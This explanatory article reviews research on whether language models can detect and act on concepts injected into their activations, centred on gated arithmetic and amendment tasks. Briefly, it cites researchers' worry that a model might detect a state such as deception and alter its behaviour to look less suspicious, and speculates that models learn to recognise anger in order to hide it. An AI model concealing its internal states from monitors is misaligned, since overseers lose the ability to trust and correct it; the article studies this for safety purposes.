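# Can language models act on their own internal states, or only report them?

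## What internal states are and how researchers plant them

Researchers who study introspection in language models ask whether a model has any access to its own internal states, meaning the numbers it computes as it turns the text it reads into the text it writes. In one 2026 experiment, a model is told to answer addition problems with only the sum, but to double the sum on any turn where it senses hidden anger. Nothing else in the text mentions anger. While the model processes a problem such as 14 + 23, the experimenters add a pattern that represents anger to its internal numbers. The correct reply is then 74. Without the pattern, or with a pattern for some other concept, the correct reply to the same text is 37.

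A reply of 74 shows that the planted pattern affected the arithmetic. People disagree about whether it shows anything more, in particular that the model identified a state of its own and then computed on the result. The answer depends on what such a state physically is and what adding one does to a model.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes that list through a stack of layers, and converts the final layer's output into probabilities for the next token. Training fixes the model's weights, which determine what each layer does. The layers compute new numbers, called activations, for each token in each text. Researchers use "internal state" to mean some pattern in a model's activations.

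*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the transformer architecture in the terms that the injection experiments use. Each token position has a residual stream, a single vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it. The vector ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, which leaves room for different layers to keep different information in different directions.

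Injection depends on this additive design. An experimenter adds a vector to the stream just as a layer does, and later layers receive a single sum in which nothing marks the injected part. If a model can detect the injection, it has to do so from the contents of that sum.

Attention moves information between tokens. At every layer, each attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's residual stream. The match between the current token's query and an earlier token's key determines how much weight the earlier token gets. The head then adds a weighted mix of the earlier tokens' values to the current token's stream. Models store earlier tokens' keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. At a later token, the model can therefore use what it computed at an earlier token as well as the word itself.

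In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can detect a concept injected earlier in a conversation. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers, and fixed the wording of the first turn in advance. They added the concept to the model's activations only while it was filling its cache for that turn. They then removed the concept and asked in the second turn whether anyone had injected one, so any trace of it had to come through the cached keys and values. With a prompt that explained how such traces could travel, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% without injection to 39.9% with it.

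Information in a transformer can move up through the layers at one position, or across from earlier positions to later ones, but never down. A late layer's output can reach the early layers only if the model writes a word and then reads that word back as input. Experimenters have to watch for this loop, because a model that infers its state from its own printed words is using only evidence that any other reader of those words would have.

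### Concept vectors and injection

To plant a state one needs a pattern whose meaning is known. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a paper that the AI company Anthropic first put online in October 2025, used a recipe that is typical of the field. He gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations at the last token before the reply. He did the same for 100 other words, averaged those recordings, and subtracted the average:

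v = a(bread) − mean of a(other words)

The subtraction cancels whatever all the prompts have in common, such as the phrasing and the fact that an answer is due. The result is a direction in activation space, the concept vector for bread. The details of the method vary. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues contrasted prompts asking the model to talk about a concept with prompts asking it to talk about anything, then extracted the main direction of difference. They checked the result by switching on the vector for a concept such as "cat", which made the model start talking about cats unprompted.

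Injection then consists of one addition. If h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, the experimenter replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

and lets the model carry on. The strength α sets how large the disturbance is. Its values do not compare across papers, since the vectors come from different recipes and different models; Lindsey mostly used 2, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues 20. Within any one set-up the range that works is narrow. As Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a plain-language account of Lindsey's work, puts it, there is a "sweet spot", below which models miss the injection and above which they hallucinate or lose coherence.

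The same addition is called steering when the aim is to change what a model does. For its best-known demonstration, "Golden Gate Claude", Anthropic amplified a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of its model Claude, which then talked about the bridge incessantly. Much of the difficulty discussed below arises because steering and concept injection are the same operation used for different purposes.

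How well the vector matches the concept is uncertain. Lindsey grants that his vectors may carry other meanings for the model besides the intended one. The model can correctly name the injected concept for many different words, which suggests that the vectors are roughly right, but "anger was injected" is always shorthand for "a vector derived from prompts about anger was injected".

The experiments also use in-context examples, which are solved cases placed in the prompt before the real question. The model picks up the pattern as it processes these examples, without any change to its weights. In the doubling task, each example is an earlier turn containing a sum and its correct answer, with or without an injection. Someone who read only the text would see that some sums are doubled but couldn't predict which.

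### The first injected-thought experiment

Lindsey's experiment was simpler than the doubling task. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half of the trials. Then he asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before the question and continued through the reply. He drew the injected concepts from a list of 50 words that ranged from "dust" and "denim" to "secrecy" and "peace". He repeated the procedure across nine Claude models, a range of layers, and strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

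A second model graded the replies. A reply counted only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and made that report no later than its first mention of the concept. The last condition excludes replies in which the model could have inferred the injection from its own written words, as a reader of the transcript could. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its normal state, remarked that this was odd, and only then reported an injection.

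The best performers, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, met all the conditions on about 20% of trials, with the injection about two-thirds of the way up the layers and at strength 2. On 100 control trials without injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect anything. The result depends on this contrast, because a model that guessed "yes" a fifth of the time would have done so on the control trials too. The 20% figure is uncertain because Lindsey ran only 50 trials for each combination of settings, so it represents about ten successes, and because it comes from the best settings found in a search over layers and strengths.

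Lindsey also tested more mundane explanations. One was that the vectors make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. The same injections did not increase affirmative answers to 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Another was that an injection makes the model more likely to talk about bread, for example, and claiming to detect a thought about bread is the quickest way to bring it up. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about a concept of its own choice. Detection in Opus 4.1 stayed at 18% of 50 trials.

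The results depended a good deal on whether the prompt explained the set-up. When the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of affirmative replies from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies looked like awareness of the injected concept. Models that had only been pretrained, without the later training that turns them into assistants, often claimed injections on control trials and showed no net ability to detect them.

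Later work has gone past 20%, which is best read as an early result. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) replicated the effect in large open-source models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced some of the circuits behind the effect and tested Gemma3-27B, an open model that reported an injection on 10.8% of injected trials. The researchers then removed the direction associated with refusing requests from the model's activations, because they hypothesized that training models to refuse also teaches them to deny having internal states. Detection rose to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The share of trials on which the model both detected the injection and named the concept, which is the closer equivalent of Lindsey's 20%, rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

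Direct training has a larger effect. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to report thoughts injected at a single token. Its accuracy on concepts absent from the training rose from 0.4% to 85%, with no false positives. This is little evidence of what models do without such training, but it shows that even a small model can learn to use the information. The prompt alone can also make a large difference. In the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3% when the prompt lacked the explanatory document.

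### Reporting a state, acting on it and changing it

All of these rates measure reports. A model reports a state when it describes the state in words, as in "I detect an injected thought about bread". It acts on a state when the state determines some other behaviour, such as whether a sum comes out doubled. It changes a state when its activations shift, for instance because of a prompt to think about something else. Success at one does not imply success at another, and Lindsey tested them separately.

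To test whether models can act on a state, Lindsey forced the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually said the word was an accident. When he injected the bread vector into the activations from before the forced reply, they more often said they had meant it. To test whether models can change a state, he asked them to copy out an unrelated sentence while thinking about aquariums. Their activations lined up with the aquarium vector more closely than when he told them not to think about aquariums. He adds that this kind of control may not require introspective awareness.

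Reports are the easiest of the three to collect and the hardest to interpret, because injecting a concept also pushes the model towards saying the concept's name. In a thought experiment of Lindsey's, researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating the neurons that drive it to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer to that question would, and the stimulation makes it say "love" next. The resulting sentence is true and causally depends on the planted state, but the model may not have registered that state before saying the word.

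Lindsey defines introspective awareness to exclude this case. The model's description of its state must be accurate. It must depend causally on that state (grounding), by a route that does not pass through the model's own earlier output (internality). It must also derive from a metacognitive representation, an internal record that the model is in the state, rather than from a direct translation of the state into words. The "love" sentence meets every requirement except the last. Lindsey says he did not demonstrate such representations directly.

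Lindsey offered indirect evidence from the form of the question. A tendency to say "bread" does not by itself make a model say "yes". To answer a yes-or-no question about injected thoughts, the model needs some intermediate result, at least that something in its activations does not fit the context. Lindsey and Macar and colleagues therefore both find detection (telling that something was injected) more interesting than identification (telling which concept it was), which they consider less surprising. Lindsey also gives less credit to correct answers to "What are you thinking about?", because the tendency to say the injected word would be enough to produce them.

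But the yes-or-no question has its own weakness, because a model could answer it correctly from a general signal that something is off, without any information about which concept is present. The doubling task is meant to avoid both problems. An anger vector pushes a model towards angry words, but has no obvious tendency to push the model towards 74 instead of 37. The model must also leave the sum alone when other concepts are injected, so a general signal is not enough to get the answer right.

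## The case that acting on a detected concept is higher-order computation

Researchers in SPAR, a programme that pairs people entering AI safety research with mentors, designed the doubling task and posted their results on the forum LessWrong in 2026. Mirko Bronzi and Damiano Fornasiere mentored the project. The team worried that a model might detect an internal state such as deception and change its behaviour to look less suspicious. Naming a planted concept does not show that a model can do this, so the team wanted a task in which the presence of a concept determines what the model must do next.

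The SPAR team argue that to answer 74 when anger is present and 37 when it is not, a model has to detect whether anger is present in its own activations. It then has to use the result as a condition, like a true-or-false variable in a computer program, and carry out a different computation depending on that result. They call this a higher-order operation over the model's own internal state, and conclude that models can use the identification of an injected concept in a computation as well as report it.

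In first-order computation, a model uses a representation to deal with whatever the representation is about. For example, a model that reads a furious letter from a customer forms a representation of the customer's anger and uses it to write a calmer reply. Higher-order computation is about the fact that the model has the representation. The doubling task seems to require higher-order computation because the text contains only a sum and an instruction that mentions anger, and nobody in it is angry. A model that follows the instruction correctly must be responding to a fact about its own activations, since no other available fact would determine the answer.

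### The two gated tasks

The SPAR team built two gated tasks, in which the correct answer depends on whether a named concept is present in the model's activations. Both use the same six emotions: anger, joy, sadness, love, fear and disgust. For each conversation, the experimenters pick one at random as the target and name it in the opening instructions. On the scored turn, they inject the target, one of the other five emotions as a distractor, or nothing. The correct answer when they inject a distractor is the same as when they inject nothing.

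The arithmetic task is the doubling task, with any of the six emotions as the target. In the amendment task, the model receives the number of an amendment to the US Constitution and summarises that amendment in one sentence. If it detects the target, it must instead summarise the next amendment, or the first if it was given the last. For example, if the number is 12 and the target is injected, the model should summarise the thirteenth amendment, which abolishes slavery. If nothing or a distractor is injected, it should summarise the twelfth, on how electors choose the president and vice-president. The instructions include a one-line summary of every amendment, so the task doesn't test whether the model remembers the Constitution.

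The distractors make the test strict because each one is itself an emotion, so the model has to tell anger from fear or sadness. With distractors like "bicycle" or "soup", a model could have scored well by reacting to anything emotional. The team kept "rage" out of the six, although it was in their wider pool of concepts, because a model that doubled the sum for rage when the target was anger would not clearly be wrong.

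### Models, vectors and strengths

The experiments covered five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download): Gemma-4-31B from Google, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B from Alibaba, and Olmo3.1-32B and Olmo3-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. The number at the end of each name is roughly how many billions of weights the model has.

The team made concept vectors for 62 concepts, including the six emotions, "helicopter", "justice" and "pie". Their method was much the same as Lindsey's, but they averaged each model's activations over its reply instead of using those at the last token before the reply. They then scaled each vector to length one, so the vectors differed only in direction.

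Choosing a strength took more care. The length of the residual stream varies between models, between layers and from one token to the next, so an addition of fixed size would be a large disturbance in one place and a negligible one in another. The team therefore made each injection proportional to the length of the activation it disturbs. They also measured how much each model could take. For every combination of model, concept and layer, they injected the concept while the model answered simple arithmetic questions, and searched for the largest strength at which it still answered them reliably. They call this limit the comprehension threshold. If c is the threshold, v the concept's direction and |h| the length of the residual stream h at a given token, the injection is

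h′ = h + m · c · |h| · v

where m is the strength as a multiple of the threshold. At m = 1 the model is on the edge of losing its arithmetic. Gemma-4-31B did best on the doubling task at m = 0.4 and Qwen3-32B at 0.8, so both had arithmetic to spare when the team asked them to double.

Each experiment is one conversation. It begins with in-context examples, in which the experimenters wrote the model's replies, and the model itself answers only the final turn. The injection covers every token of the user's turn and stops before the answer, so it affects the answer through the cached keys and values. For each model, the experimenters tried a range of injection strengths with a fixed number of examples, then kept the best strength and varied the number of examples. Choosing the best strength this way slightly overstates a model's performance, as it did in Lindsey's experiment.

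The models answered without a chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before an answer. A second model, Qwen3-8B, graded the replies and rejected any arithmetic answer that contained words or working. For amendments, it judged only which amendment a reply described, without knowing which was correct, and a short program compared its judgment with the correct answer.

The ban on written working matters because a model that could write "I notice some anger here, so I should double" might be reacting to its own sentence. In the arithmetic task, the model can't react to the start of its answer either, because doubling a positive whole number always changes its first digit. The first thing the model writes therefore commits it to one answer or the other, so any detection must be complete by then.

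### Why a doubled sum is harder to explain away than a word

If the SPAR team had asked the models to name the injected emotion, a correct answer would have been ambiguous, because the injection itself makes a model more likely to say the emotion's name. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues turned the injection off before the model replied, but this solves only part of the problem, because the cache still holds traces of the concept that can make related words more likely. A higher probability for the right concept could therefore come from recognition or from the remaining effect of the injection.

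Nothing about anger favours doubling a sum. Even if something did, perhaps because angry text tends to exaggerate, choosing the target at random would reveal it. The model should double the sum in response to the anger vector when anger is the conversation's target, but leave the sum alone when the target is joy. A built-in link between anger and larger numbers would help in the first case and hurt equally in the second. If a model gets both right, the link between anger and doubling must come from the instructions and examples in its context.

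General damage doesn't explain the results well either. If an injection merely confused the model, the model would give many different wrong sums and rarely the exact double. The amendment task is a little more vulnerable to this objection, since a confused model might well slip to a neighbouring item in a list. Distractors guard against this, because if confusion caused the slips, injecting the wrong emotion should cause about as many as injecting the right one.

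An intervention can cause an accurate self-report by a path that doesn't run through the state the report describes. A 2025 paper by Morris and Plunkett calls this "causal bypassing", a term also used in *Emergent Introspection Does Not Replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a post reporting no case of Lindsey's effect in that model that met its strict criteria. Morris and Plunkett thought that most tests of introspection fail to exclude bypassing, and that concept injection comes closest to doing so. A gated task leaves even less room for it. A spoken report can use the path that training created from the anger vector to the word "anger", but the model has no ready-made path from that vector to a doubled sum and has to set one up from what it reads in the conversation.

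Reports can also mislead by making a planted state look as if it had left no usable trace. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) compared what models wrote after injections of pain and various emotions with what they wrote from the text alone. In free text, no injection made any of the models name the planted state more often, and injecting calm in one configuration cut the naming of calm from 57% to 8%. When a Qwen model had to choose between "anger" and "fear", injecting anger raised its relative probability for "anger" in 97% of trials, compared with 68% from the text, after correction for the effect of a sham. Yet it chose "anger" less often, in 48% of trials instead of 59%. So an injection can shift a model's probabilities toward the planted state even when the model chooses the matching word less often. The paper did not test whether the models could use this information to double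 a sum, and they may have been able to.

Unlike in the gated tasks, a planted state can also influence behaviour without any instruction. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had each model write about two zones with meaningless names, then injected a pleasant or unpleasant state while the model reprocessed the passages about one of them. The text was the same in every condition, and the injection was off when the model chose a zone. In five of seven open-weight models, the injected state still shifted the choice towards zones with pleasant injections and away from zones with unpleasant ones.

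That is action on an internal state, but it doesn't require detecting the state. A pleasant state may simply make whatever goes with it more attractive, so that the choice follows from the state's ordinary effect. Doubling, by contrast, is not an ordinary effect of anger. Qwen3-32B, one of the two models without a robust effect in Berg and Kaiser's study, was also one of the two best performers on the doubling task, along with Gemma-4-31B. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different vectors and measures, but it counts against the idea that gating merely reflects how easily injections influence a model.

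### What a given accuracy can show

How much a score on a gated task proves depends on what a model could score without doing the task as intended. Suppose, for example, that the experimenters inject the target on half of the turns, a distractor on a quarter and nothing on the rest.

| What the model does | Target (half of turns) | Distractor (a quarter) | Nothing (a quarter) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
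| Ignores every injection | wrong | right | right | 50% |
| Doubles every sum | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |
| Doubles after any disturbance | right | wrong | right | 75% |
| Doubles after the target only | right | right | right | 100% |

A model that always gives the plain sum scores 50% while using its activations only for addition. The baseline here is therefore 50%, even though a random guess would almost never be the right sum.

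A model could realistically react to every disturbance. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi, Kitts and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models by disturbing their activations with meaningless changes. Dropout sets some activations to zero, and Gaussian noise adds random amounts to them. When asked which of several sentences had been disturbed, all eight models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. A model with this ability could reach 75% in the illustration above without being able to tell one emotion from another. The distractors in the gated tasks are meant to separate this ability from a response to the named concept. Fornasiere and Bronzi also mentored the SPAR project.

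Scores between these landmarks need more care. Let x be the share of target turns on which a model doubles, y the share of distractor turns and z the share of turns with no injection. Then

accuracy = ½x + ¼(1 − y) + ¼(1 − z)

A score of 60% could come from a model that has a weak form of the relevant ability, doubling on a fifth of target turns and never at the wrong time (x = 0.2, y = z = 0). It could also come from a model that lacks the ability and doubles after 40% of all injections regardless of their content (x = y = 0.4, z = 0).

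A score above 75% removes this ambiguity. If a model treats targets and distractors alike, x equals y and the formula reduces to ½ + ¼x − ¼z, which cannot exceed ¾. A higher score therefore means the model doubled more often for the named emotion than for the others. With other proportions of targets and distractors, the threshold changes, but there is always a score that indiscriminate reactions cannot reach.

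Averaging over emotions can also hide differences between them. In this illustration, a model that responds perfectly to four of the six emotions and ignores the other two would average 83%. So would a model that catches two-thirds of the targets for each emotion and never doubles wrongly. The most informative results therefore separate turns with a target from turns with a distractor or nothing, and one emotion from another. The SPAR team reports both breakdowns.

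### Results by model

Averaged across the kinds of turn, accuracy on the doubling task rose with the number of examples in four of the five models. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B were the most accurate, while Olmo3-7B stayed close to its starting level however many examples it saw.

| Model | Doubling when the target is present | Distractor or no injection | Amendment task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | learns to double | mostly leaves the sum alone | clearly above the baseline |
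| Qwen3-32B | learns to double | mostly leaves the sum alone | near or below the baseline |
| Olmo3.1-32B | does not learn selective doubling | doubles when it should not | near or below the baseline |
| Qwen3-8B | almost never doubles | mostly leaves the sum alone | near or below the baseline |
| Olmo3-7B | almost never doubles | mostly leaves the sum alone | near or below the baseline |

Only Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B learned the task. Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B behaved like the model in the first row of the scoring example, and got most of their correct answers on turns where ignoring the injection was right. Olmo3.1-32B learned from the examples that some sums get doubled, but not which ones. Size alone doesn't explain these results, since Olmo3.1-32B is slightly larger than Gemma-4-31B.

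The models differed more on the amendment task, where only Gemma-4-31B learned to summarise the next amendment when the target was present. The other four almost always summarised the amendment they had been asked about. It isn't clear why Qwen3-32B, which could double a sum on cue, could not do this. The amendment task requires more steps after detection, since the model has to find the next number, recall that amendment's summary and put it into a sentence. Qwen3-32B may detect the emotion but fail at one of these later steps. The team did not test where the failure occurs.

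The injection strengths at which each model scored best on amendments are consistent with this. Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B did best at a tenth of the comprehension threshold, Olmo3.1-32B at a fifth, and Gemma-4-31B at half. A model that can't use an injection does best when the injection is weak, because a weak injection interferes least with its usual answers. The final tests therefore gave the two smallest models very little to detect, although the earlier search over strengths had found no stronger injection at which they scored higher.

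Gemma-4-31B scored above the baseline on amendments even with no examples, which the SPAR team consider their most surprising result. It is also the result that best supports their argument. When there are examples, a model can do the task by pattern matching. The cached traces of earlier turns include the injections, so the model could detect that the current turn resembles those on which the answer was doubled, and double its answer again. It could do this without connecting the injected pattern to the word "anger". The examples would teach the model the same rule if the experimenters called the pattern "blip".

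This route is unavailable without examples. The model has only an instruction that names anger and an unlabelled activation pattern. To respond correctly, it has to connect the two, so the planted pattern must already count as anger for the model in some usable sense. With anger as the target, Gemma-4-31B did well from the instruction alone and nearly solved the amendment task when given examples.

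### Results by emotion

Accuracy depended heavily on the target emotion. Gemma-4-31B did well with anger, joy, sadness and love but much worse with fear and disgust. Its accuracy at doubling was nearly perfect for anger, and Qwen3-32B also did better on anger than on average. A model that doubled for every emotion would get all the distractor turns wrong, so nearly perfect accuracy rules out indiscriminate reactions under any reasonable mix of turns.

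Fear and disgust also failed on the amendment task, while the other four emotions worked again. This suggests that Gemma-4-31B has trouble detecting those two emotions. If its trouble were in turning a detected emotion into a new answer, failures would probably depend on whether the answer was a sum or an amendment, rather than on the emotion.

The SPAR team guess that a model trained to be polite might learn to recognise its own anger because recognising it helps to hide it. Developers train models to be polite largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of replies shape the model's behaviour. The team cite *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma*, a LessWrong post that compares Gemma 4 with the older Gemma 3. Its researchers measured how far each model's activations moved over 20 turns from those of a neutral coding conversation, along a direction associated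 with the usual assistant persona. Gemma 4 stayed near the neutral baseline, while Gemma 3 moved much further from it.

The SPAR team did not test their guess, and there are reasons to doubt it. A model that stays near a neutral baseline may rarely enter an angry state, so it would have little need for a mechanism that notices and conceals anger. The guess also doesn't explain why Gemma-4-31B detected joy and love well, since developers have no general reason to make a model hide them. The vectors may instead differ in quality. The team derived them from what the models wrote when asked to talk about each emotion, and writing about fear or disgust may produce a less distinctive pattern than writing about anger. One could test this by making several vectors for each emotion from different kinds of text and checking whether the models still fail to detect fear and disgust.

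### Layer and strength

The SPAR team also ran two tasks about the injection itself. In the layer task, they injected a concept roughly 15%, 50% or 85% of the way up the model, and the model had to answer "early", "middle" or "late". For Gemma-4-31B, which has 60 layers, these depths were layers 9, 30 and 51. In the strength task, the model had to say whether an injection was low, medium or high. For instance, it might see one example with "cat" at high strength and another with "dog" at medium strength, then have to grade an injection of "elephant". In both tasks, the concept in the final question never appeared in the examples.

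With enough examples, all five models located the layer more accurately than chance. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B were nearly perfect on both the layer and strength tasks, Qwen3-8B was less consistent on strength, and the two Olmo models did worst. With few examples, most models scored below chance on the layer task because they put much of their probability on openings such as "Sure" or "Please" instead of on any of the three labels.

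The team then tested conditions that the examples had not covered. After seeing examples at only three strengths, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B graded the strengths in between sensibly, moving from "low" to "medium" to "high" as the injection grew. This suggests a continuous signal of injection strength rather than three memorised cases. Results for new layers were less accurate. Qwen3-32B mostly chose the nearest label, but tended to label the first seven layers "middle" or "late". Gemma-4-31B distinguished early layers from late ones, but seldom used "middle". The other three models failed to generalise on either task.

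These results bear on the first step of the argument. The labels "late" and "high" have nothing to do with cats, so a push towards cat-related words can't produce the right label. The models must have information about the disturbance that is separate from its topic. The earlier *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) tested whether models could detect an injected concept, name it and judge its strength under several prompt formats, and found that they were better at judging strength than at naming the concept. But the layer and strength tasks can't support the claim that models detect a particular concept in themselves, because a model could grade an injection correctly with no information about its topic. The evidence for that claim comes from the gated tasks and their distractors.

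### How strong the argument is

The SPAR team put examples in the prompt instead of training the models. Fonseca Rivera had shown that a small model can be trained to report injections, but training may create the ability it is meant to reveal. A few examples in a prompt can't create a new mechanism. If they are enough for a model to grade strengths or double the right sums, its activations already contained the information and it already had some way of using it. Fornasiere and colleagues found something similar with meaningless disturbances. Most of their models could not tell dropout from noise at first, but most of these learned to do so from examples in the prompt.

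Correct gating also shows privileged access in a limited sense, because the model has information about its states that an outside observer of the same text lacks. Someone reading only the transcript cannot tell which sums the model should double, although someone with access to the activations could, since a probe (a small classifier trained on a model's activations) would easily find the injected vector. The SPAR team accept that it is contested whether models have better information about their own states than such outside tools could obtain. They treat the possibility as a reason to try asking models, but their case for higher-order computation does not depend on it.

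The evidence for the three steps is good for anger in Gemma-4-31B. The model responds to a planted state that the text doesn't reveal, and it responds more to the named emotion than to others. It does what the instruction specifies, which the state alone would not cause, without writing out any reasoning. The same holds for Qwen3-32B, but only on the doubling task. The evidence is weak or absent for the other three models, and for fear and disgust even in Gemma-4-31B.

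The description of these steps as higher-order is more doubtful. The experiments establish that a state inside the model can trigger an arbitrary change in behaviour. The SPAR team go further and say that the model has thereby identified a state as its own. A sceptic can accept every result and reply that the model has only carried out an ordinary conditional, triggered by an activation pattern instead of the usual word in the prompt.

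## The objection that it is an ordinary conditional

Suppose the SPAR team had asked a model to double the sum whenever the user sounds angry. A user writes "Just add 14 and 23, for heaven's sake", and the model answers 74. Few people would call that introspection, even though here too the doubling depends on the model's activations. The anger in the message can affect the answer only by becoming a pattern in those activations, and every conditional that a transformer follows works this way.

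So a computation can't be higher-order just because an activation pattern decides the answer. Otherwise, following any instruction with an "if" in it would count. In the doubling task, the experimenters leave out the angry words and add the pattern directly. The sceptic argues that the later layers then do what they would have done with an angry message. On this view, the model checks whether the message is angry, which is a condition about the input. It gets the wrong result because the experimenters have tampered with its activations, but the check doesn't require it to represent the tampering.

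The experiment is like giving a drug that makes calm voices sound furious to a listener who has agreed to raise a hand whenever the speaker gets angry. The listener raises a hand although the speaker is calm, and only a fact about the listener's brain explains why. But the listener has misheard the speaker, not inspected their own brain. The SPAR team are right that a model which doubles the right sums is responding to a fact about its own activations, but the listener is also responding to a fact about their own brain. A response can be caused by one thing and be about another, and the experiment controls only the cause.

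Lindsey raised a version of this worry about his own experiments. His concept vectors come from activations that models produce in response to text, so injecting one might make a model "hallucinate" text about the concept. Something like this happened at high strengths, where injecting "dust" led a model to mention "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust", as if it were looking at one. At moderate strengths, models could name an injected concept and still copy out the sentence they were reading, so the injection had not overwritten the text. This is less reassuring when the concept is an emotion, because a model might copy a sentence exactly and still misjudge its tone, as a person can.

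The wording of the gated tasks is also compatible with the sceptic's account. Under the amendment instruction, the model must judge whether it senses a hidden emotion concept being injected while it reads the user's message. Without the word "injected", that is close to a question about undertone, which models constantly encounter in ordinary text. The SPAR team suggest that models may treat steering as a variable in their environment, which fits the sceptic's account at least as well as the team's own.

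### Three procedures that double the right sums

The objection is easier to judge once one asks what the model might be computing. At least three procedures would produce the right answers.

The sceptic thinks the model is following an ordinary conditional and treating the injected anger as part of its input. The model has learned from its training text to recognise anger in what it reads. The instruction links anger to doubling, and the injection triggers the same recognition that an angry sentence would.

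A fixed threshold would also work. Engineers already use one in conditional steering, which intervenes in a model only when its activations show a certain sign. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, describe the general form. If h is the residual stream, v a vector that steers the model away from toxic language, for example, and α the strength, then at each step the engineer's program replaces h with

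h + α · g(h) · v

where g(h) is a gate with a value between 0 and 1. In a method called CAST, the gate is 1 when h lines up closely enough with a chosen direction, and 0 otherwise. In another, DSAS, a probe sets the gate anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on how strongly it detects the unwanted behaviour. Fereidouni and colleagues add finer checks, which restrict the change to those numbers in h that carry information about the concept and currently look more like the unwanted behaviour than the wanted one. In a version of Gemma-3 with 4 billion weights, CAST cut the share of toxic continuations from 6.52% to 3.70%. With the finer checks it fell to 2.14%.

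These gates detect a concept in a model's activations and change the model's behaviour as a result. Nobody supposes that they involve any self-knowledge. A programmer could build the doubling task in the same way:

g(h) = 1 if h lies far enough along the anger direction, otherwise 0

answer = (1 + g(h)) × (a + b)

For 14 + 23, the conditional gives 74 or 37, and it ignores the distractors as long as the other emotions point in different enough directions. Training may have produced an equivalent conditional inside the model. A commenter on a LessWrong post by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues argued that detection is almost the easy part, because a linear boundary can separate nearly any concept from the rest in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The commenter was more interested in how a model uses what it detects to choose between behaviours.

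A gated task does require more than CAST does. With CAST, an engineer picks the direction in advance. In the doubling task, the target changes from one conversation to the next, so the model has to find the right direction itself from the word "anger" in the instruction. But an ordinary attention head could do this by taking its query from the user's turn and its key from the word "anger" in the instruction, then scoring how well they match. Nobody has shown that Gemma-4-31B does this. If it did, it would be comparing two representations of anger, neither of which is a representation of the model itself.

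But the SPAR team's conclusion requires the model to represent its own state. The model would have to detect that anger is active in its own processing and double the sum for that reason.

| Procedure | What makes the model double the sum | Likely effect of a truly angry message with no injection | Does the model represent its own state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger passes for input | The message seems angry | Doubles | No |
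| Fixed threshold | The activations lie far enough along the anger direction | Doubles, if angry text moves the activations the same way | No |
| Own-state representation | The model registers that anger is active in its own processing | Can leave the sum alone, if the model traces the anger to the text | Yes |

All of these procedures give the same answers when the experimenters inject the target, a distractor or nothing, so even perfect accuracy wouldn't show which one the model uses. Turns with a truly angry message might, if the instruction told the model to double only for planted anger, but the SPAR team did not include any. If the model doubled on those turns as well, that would be strong evidence for the sceptic. If it didn't, the case for an own-state representation would be stronger but not settled, because an injection covers every token of the turn and may be stronger than anything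 text produces, which a second threshold could detect. Interventions on the model's activations may separate the procedures more cleanly.

### Whether the model only matches its examples

Where results depend on examples in the prompt, the sceptic can also explain them as pattern matching between the current turn and earlier ones. Lindsey raised a similar doubt about an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which models learned from labelled examples to report how far their activations lay along a chosen direction. He pointed out that the models might have relied on the meaning of the example texts rather than on their earlier activations. In the gated tasks the text contains no such clue, so any matching has to use the activations. But such matching still wouldn't require the model to treat the activations as a state of its own.

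Gemma-4-31B's success at the amendment task without examples rules out this explanation for that result. It isn't evidence against the idea that the model treats the injected anger as part of its input, and may even support it. Models have had a lot of practice judging whether text is angry, and presumably none detecting injections. If injected anger affects the later layers much as anger in the message would, a model should be able to follow the instruction without examples, which is the result the SPAR team found most surprising.

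The layer task has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. No message is angry in an "early" or "late" way, so it is hard to see how the content of the input could lead a model to report the depth of an injection. The report seems to draw on information about the model's own processing. But the models learned to use the labels from examples, so they may have matched each new injection to the most similar earlier one. The amendment result without examples rules out that kind of matching, but the content of the input could still explain it. Both explanations would be much less plausible for a model that reliably reported the depth of an injection from an instruction alone.

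### Lindsey's four criteria

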